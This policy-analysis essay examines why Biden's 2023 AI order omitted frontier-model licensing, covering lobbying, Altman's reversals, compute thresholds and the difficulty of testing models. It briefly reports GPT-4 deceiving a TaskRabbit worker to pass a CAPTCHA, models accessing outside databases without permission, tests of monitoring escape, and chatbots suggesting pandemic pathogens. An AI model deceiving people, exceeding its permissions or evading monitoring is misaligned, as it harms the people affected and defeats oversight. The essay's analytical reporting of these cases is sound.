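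Much of the activity in these figures can't have influenced Biden's decision on licensing. About 80% of AI lobbyists worked for industries outside technology, such as health care, finance and defense, which had more reason to care about rules for using AI than about a license for frontier models. Public Citizen also attributes part of the increase to the order's release, so some lobbyists were reacting to the order. Its report also gives a figure of $957 million, which is even less informative because it covers everything these organizations spent on federal lobbying in 2023, including on issues unrelated to AI.

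Critics have also looked for influence in the careers of Biden's advisers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to trace how Ben Buchanan joined the administration. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, worked in Biden's White House in 2021 and 2022 and recruited Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. The charity Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round in 2021.

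Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, claimed in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that the connections don't show that donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

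The connections are real, but they are a poor explanation for why the order didn't require licenses. Matheny later supported strict conditions on the most capable models, and CSET's executive director was open to a licensing agency. If this network had written the order, it might have been stricter.

### Two leading companies asked for a license and did not get one

Microsoft is the strongest evidence that the companies' preferences did not decide the matter. It had money, access and the most detailed plan, but the order Biden signed seven weeks after Smith's September 2023 testimony for the company did not require a license. Smith had written in that testimony that the risks of frontier models were too important to leave to self-regulation. He wanted Congress to consider a license that might include controls on deployment, based partly on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining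 risks. He also suggested that countries recognize one another's safety decisions, as they do for aircraft, so that a model approved in one country could be used in another without a second review.

This evidence is weaker because Smith asked Congress, not Biden, to require licenses. Altman also made his proposal in Senate testimony. Microsoft did propose an executive order in May, but it concerned government purchasing. Nothing Microsoft or OpenAI published shows that the White House turned down a request from them to license models by executive order.

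It is also unclear how hard OpenAI pushed. It reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The 2023 figure understates its influence, since a dinner with dozens of lawmakers can have more effect than a lobbying contract. But it doesn't suggest a major campaign to pass a licensing law.

Support from market leaders may even have made a license less attractive. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists stifled competition among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause. An official worried about competition had reason to be suspicious when OpenAI and its largest investor both recommended a license.

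The companies' disagreement probably mattered more in Congress than in the White House. To pass a licensing law, supporters would have had to agree on a threshold, an agency and a set of conditions, while opponents only had to persuade enough lawmakers to wait. Google, Meta and the venture investors could therefore have helped to prevent licensing without coordinating or supporting one another's alternatives.

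The evidence of industry influence is stronger for an order Trump considered in May 2026 than for Biden's order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign a draft order on government reviews of new models. Trump called off the signing hours before it was due. That account identifies the lobbyists, their request and a decision that followed almost immediately. The accounts of Biden's order establish meetings and similar wording, but not that sequence. The 2026 lobbying didn't stop the policy altogether, since Trump signed a version of the order in June.

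### What Altman said in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, almost two years after he proposed a license, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz, its chairman, asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz asked Altman about approval by the government. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduces the hearing with a broader claim, that Altman rejected proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. But a developer can test its own model, or pay someone else to test it, without government approval, and Altman didn't object to that.

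When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good. But he added that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far.

When Altman first explained why prior approval would be disastrous, he talked mostly about other things, such as access to training data and the need to build chips and data centers in the United States. He gave a more relevant reason later, when Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said that OpenAI often launched products later there because models first had to go through a long process. He expected regulators in some places to keep out models that were "quite safe and robust".

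Smith had changed his position too. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he agrees with Altman and warns that the country must be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation.

Cruz's question was arguably loaded, and neither Altman nor Smith had wanted to license every AI product in 2023. Altman had specifically excluded the models of the time. But both men now gave general warnings against prior approval and made no exception for the most dangerous models. Schatz didn't press them on this, and said he didn't think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval.

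### How companies reacted to the reviews of 2026

OpenAI kept to its new position when the government began reviewing models before release. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Shape AI Collaborations in Washington Meetings* reported that Altman wrote that Trump's June 2026 order "gets the balance right". In Washington that week, he urged members of Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he wanted them to fund more testing at the Commerce Department instead, with more experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. This would make the government better at finding dangerous models but give it no new power to block them.

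Altman stayed friendly when officials had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI released the model to the public after saying the government had given it the go-ahead. In September, when Lutnick interviewed him at a conference, Altman called the voluntary review of the company's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

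That setting is a reason to discount the praise, because a company whose next product depends on officials' goodwill is unlikely to criticize them in public. Altman's message to Congress is better evidence of what he wanted, because he was trying to stop the voluntary arrangement from becoming a legal requirement.

The industry was still divided, but OpenAI had changed sides. Anthropic had moved in the other direction, or had at least become more explicit. Even while the government was blocking Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases.

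### How firm the support was in 2023

One explanation for Altman's reversal is that he never really wanted a license. His written proposal allowed for registration instead, and the threshold he proposed would probably have exempted every product OpenAI sold at the time. In June 2023, while he was touring the world calling for regulation, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Calling for a law that Congress was unlikely to pass soon carried little risk for OpenAI and made the company look responsible.

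Altman's later conduct supports this suspicion. In 2023 he told the Senate that a license should apply once models reached dangerous levels of ability. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale, the first of its models to get that rating. This is close to the situation he had described, yet a few months earlier he had asked Congress not to require approval.

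The other explanation is that Altman changed his mind. Between the two hearings, developers released many models more capable than GPT-4 without causing the disasters some people had feared. Chinese competitors came closer, and Altman told the 2025 hearing that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". Someone who had sincerely supported a license could reasonably have decided that the delay from licensing would now do more harm and that the danger was less immediate. This explains his position in 2025 better than his position in 2026, when the danger was much more obvious, though by then he had also seen how unpredictably officials could use a power to block models.

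Politics had changed as well. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Smith's reversal at the same hearing makes that more plausible, since two executives are unlikely to have had the same private change of heart. But Trump's election can't be the whole explanation. In August 2024, while Biden was still president, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

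An executive can also sincerely support a license while it is a distant idea and oppose it once the details are written down. The reversals came too late to influence Biden's officials in October 2023. But if Biden had asked Congress for a licensing law that autumn, lawmakers would probably still have been debating it the following August, when OpenAI was opposing a milder bill in California.

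## Could anyone have said which models needed a license?

A licensing office needs a rule for deciding which models to examine, a test that a model can pass or fail, and staff who can judge the results. Without all three, Biden's officials could have had clear legal authority and still not known how to use it. In 2023 they could have written a rough rule for choosing models, but they had much less idea what a model should have to do to pass.

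### Capability, compute or use

A law could require a license based on what a model can do, how much computation was used to train it, or what people use it for. Altman preferred the first option, but The Washington Times (2023) reported that he was reluctant to give the Senate details and offered his examples, manipulation and biological agents, "in the spirit of just opining".

People wanted licenses because of dangerous abilities, so capability is the natural trigger for requiring one. But it is a poor trigger for a license to train, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained. A rule based on capability would also need a cutoff. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had published an experiment in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, and appeared to trick the worker into solving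 it. This was certainly manipulation, but so is a lot of advertising, and Altman did not say how many people a model would have to fool, or about what, before it needed a license.

Biden's order left the Commerce Secretary to work out a lasting definition of the models that companies had to report. Paul Scharre, who had attended the White House briefing, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to require reporting. A licensing rule would have needed a more careful definition, because companies would have needed permission for the models it covered rather than only having to report them.

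Compute is a very practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for the abilities that policymakers cared about. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that a compute threshold gives companies a reason to get similar performance while staying just below it, especially if they fear that reporting will expose trade secrets. A license requirement would give them a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold than a reporting requirement does.

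A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that ran on its developers' own server and generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. It was far smaller than any frontier model, and the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences probably wouldn't have covered it either, because it worked with chemicals. Company size is no better a guide. Warren and Graham's bill would have licensed only dominant platforms, and OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

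The government has the most experience with licensing by use, because the FDA has approved medical devices that contain AI since 1995. An examiner can test such a device on its one task, just as a crash test can imitate real accidents. Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator could set standards for a technology that nobody designed for a specific task. Licensing by use would therefore have suited Blumenthal and Hawley's face-recognition example much better than their other example, GPT-4.

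Any of these rules would also have to cover updates, because developers change their models after release, and a change can fix one problem while creating another. A licensing office would have to decide which changes need a new application. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI devices describe limited future updates in their original application, so that a single approval covers them. That approval would not cover using the device on a different group of patients. A similar line is hard to draw for a chatbot, since training that makes it better at fixing software may also make it better at attacking software.

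### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

When Biden signed his order, the research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the order's threshold of 10^26. According to Henshall, Epoch had also found that the computation used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, it would grow fivefold in about 14 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest models would have crossed the threshold around May 2024, which fits the White House's aim of covering the next generation of models.

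Meanwhile, developers learn to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is about a seventh of what GPT-4 used. In Kapoor and Narayanan's example of image recognition, the computation needed fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. At sixfold a year, it would fall that far in a little over two years.

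Officials would therefore have to divide the threshold by six each year to keep covering every model with a given dangerous ability, but multiply it by four each year to cover only the largest models.

| Date | Operations needed for the same ability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| October 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
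| October 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of 576. Both are extrapolations, and an average gain across many benchmarks may not apply to a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to a ninth in two years. Lowering the threshold to keep covering a dangerous ability would soon bring in start-ups and university laboratories, while raising it to keep up with the largest models would let smaller developers reach the same ability without a license.

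Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the problem is real. In December 2026 its chief science officer published data on how the company trains its models (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) quotes Kaplan as writing that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figures include the later stages of training.

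If Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of those models. A license with the same threshold would not have applied to them either. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill also uses the 10^26 threshold, so it would not cover them.

But "most" allows for exceptions. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted in reply to backslashN that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. If it did, the 2023 threshold would still have covered the two models that alarmed officials most in June 2026.

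### Looking for a better number

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company limit its own progress using several measurements. One was pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. A company would promise not to pass a given limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

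Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that limiting only the earlier stage of training could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

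After three years of trying simpler numerical measures, Anthropic, a leading developer, had concluded that there was no good substitute for testing the model. The company would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. This is close to the capability threshold Altman wanted in 2023.

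A law can use compute to decide which models officials examine and expected harm to decide whether they can block one. Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill in 2026 that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This was a tenth of the threshold the company had suggested for registration in 2023. But the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports.

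David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that the rules could burden smaller developers. He is probably right that many ordinary companies will train models above 10^25 as computing gets cheaper. But raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt even more of the Claude models that Kaplan described. The bill's limit on harm would protect small developers from having their models blocked without good reason only if someone could reliably predict the harm.

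### What a test could show in 2023

In 2023 researchers could get alarming answers from chatbots, but they could not show how much those answers added to the danger. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The researchers warned that once someone had credibly identified a pathogen as capable of causing a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible.

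Guha and colleagues searched Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. They concluded that the extra risk from language models was still unclear. An attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, so the government might do more good by controlling those. They compared the alarm about language models with the reaction to synthetic biology in 2010, when a scientist announced a life form made with a computer-designed genome. Congress held a hearing and commentators feared an outbreak of home-made viruses, but the amateur biologists of the time were mostly beginners.

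A more informative test compares people who have a model with people who don't. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that measure how much a model improves novices' success rate in a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. These experiments take much longer than questioning a chatbot, and the testers need a harmless task that is similar enough to an attack for the results to be informative.

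Even a good experiment would leave a licensing officer with a difficult decision. Suppose one of 20 novices succeeds at the task without a model, and two of another 20 succeed with one. The success rate has doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A much larger experiment might confirm it, but the officer would still have to judge whether raising a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% was enough to keep a useful product off the market.

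Red-team tests are also better at showing that a model can help with an attack than at showing that it can't, because a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed where the testers failed. A regulator that grants a license is relying on the less reliable result, the testers' failure to find a serious problem.

Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 and testing it for dangerous abilities. He also said the model was more likely than other widely used models to refuse harmful requests. A regulator could have taken this as evidence that OpenAI was careful, or that GPT-4 was safer than its competitors, but could not have used it to determine whether GPT-4 was safe enough, because nobody had set a standard for how safe a model had to be.

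If Biden had created a licensing office in October 2023, it would have had no official test to apply. The government was still only beginning to write its own tests in June 2024, when Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the country still needed to "advance the science" of making AI systems safe. The AI Safety Institute's first guidance was due by the end of July, nine months after Biden signed the order. It would cover topics such as how to test whether a model increased the risk of biological weapons and how to organize red-team tests. The institute planned to start testing companies' models itself that summer.

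### Who would have judged the results

The government also lacked examiners. Guha and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that no federal agency was well placed or had the resources to audit AI systems. Stanford HAI warned in its November 2023 policy brief that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear rules on who had to apply, and standards for testing models before release. Setting these up would take "months, if not years".

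The Commerce Department had some of the necessary experience, but it was spread across separate agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security had experience reviewing and refusing license applications but little in testing AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote technical standards but did not enforce them. The AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to study and test frontier models, was created only as a result of the order. At first, the department would have had to rely heavily on tests run by the companies seeking licenses.

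Hiring experts would have solved only part of the problem. A licensing agency would also have to process renewals, watch for developers who never applied, and decide when to revoke a license. It would need to know about medicine, banking and other fields where regulators already have specialists. Guha and colleagues thought a single agency would struggle to draw on that knowledge without duplicating the regulators' work.

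Speed would also have been a problem. The FDA's median review time for new drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. A company that sells a drug for many years can tolerate a ten-month review, but an AI developer that releases a new model every few months might have a better one ready before the regulator finished reviewing the old one.

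### Mistakes cost less under a reporting rule

Guha and colleagues saw difficulties with the alternatives to licensing. A disclosure rule may ask for information that nobody can collect, and officials need technical knowledge to check what companies tell them. Registration criteria may not match the real risks, and developers may evade them. Auditors need agreed criteria and must be independent of the companies they audit, which is expensive. But a licensing office has to solve most of the same problems and also decide who should be refused a license.

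A badly drawn threshold would do much less harm in a reporting rule than in a licensing law. If Biden's order had covered ten harmless models by mistake, each developer might have lost about a day of one employee's time, going by the estimate that chief executives gave Buchanan. Under a licensing law, all ten products would have had to wait for approval, and the agency would have had less time for dangerous models. If the threshold had missed a dangerous model, neither system would have worked. Officials who knew their threshold was crude therefore had a good reason to start with reporting, even if they expected licensing to be necessary later.

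Reporting could also supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose their evidence, and giving officials ways to check it. Biden's reporting duty rested on similar reasoning but had little time to work, since it lasted less than fifteen months.

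### The case for a rough license

Supporters of licensing could reasonably reply that regulators rarely begin with good definitions, as the early history of drug law shows, and that waiting for a complete science of AI safety might mean never opening an agency. Congress could have let a licensing agency revise its compute threshold, as Biden's order let the Commerce Secretary do.

The government also didn't need a general theory of dangerous models to know which companies to contact. Only a few companies could train a frontier model in 2023, and officials were already meeting most of them. Congress could have required any company planning an unusually large training run to get a license, and let the agency exempt models that were clearly harmless. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework relied on an example for much the same reason. Every company in the industry would have had a fair idea of what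 "a model like GPT-4" meant, even though the phrase is vague as a legal standard.

Guha and colleagues suggested testing models in a regulatory sandbox before introducing a license. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators have used sandboxes for new payment and banking technology, and this has helped them write better rules. An AI sandbox would have let officials practice judging models without immediately putting a company's product at risk.

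These replies are convincing about which models to examine, but less so about how to judge them. An agency can work with a crude threshold as long as its examiners make sensible decisions about the models above it. In 2023 they would have had no pass mark, no official tests and little experience, so their decisions would have been hard to predict and harder to defend in court. The agency might have refused safe models out of caution, or approved nearly everything because it depended on the companies.

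### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The American and British governments each set up an institute to test frontier models with developers' cooperation. By 2026 it was much easier to show that a model was dangerous, partly because models had become more capable. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks were now documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. OpenAI had rated its own Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. A licensing officer would have had far better grounds for refusing a model than in 2023.

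However, it had become harder to show that a model was safe enough to approve. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify their releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. If a model can't do tasks that are easier than a real attack, it probably can't carry out the attack. Once models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer be used to set that limit. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open mathematics questions in FrontierMath. This would help researchers tell very capable models apart, but success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards would resist a determined criminal.

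The main difficulty in the June 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic over Fable's safeguards was the same as in the pandemic exercise three years earlier. To settle the dispute, officials would have needed to show what attackers could do with Fable that they couldn't do without it. Their evidence is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made that comparison.

Government testing has closed only part of the gap, because an institute can measure what a model does under certain conditions, but Congress or a regulator still has to decide how much risk to accept. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, and that the choice of which companies to cover will affect how the state manages risks for years.

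The federal rules are even less clear, because Trump's framework was still secret when Conner asked in October which models it covered. But the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, and officials reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos. In both cases, officials seem to have responded to what the models could do, not to how much computation went into them.

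Comparing a new model with one that has already caused alarm is a workable way to decide which developer to call, but it would be a poor basis for a licensing law. A developer planning its next model can't know how similar to Mythos the model would have to be to need a license, and the tests it might use to find out are classified.
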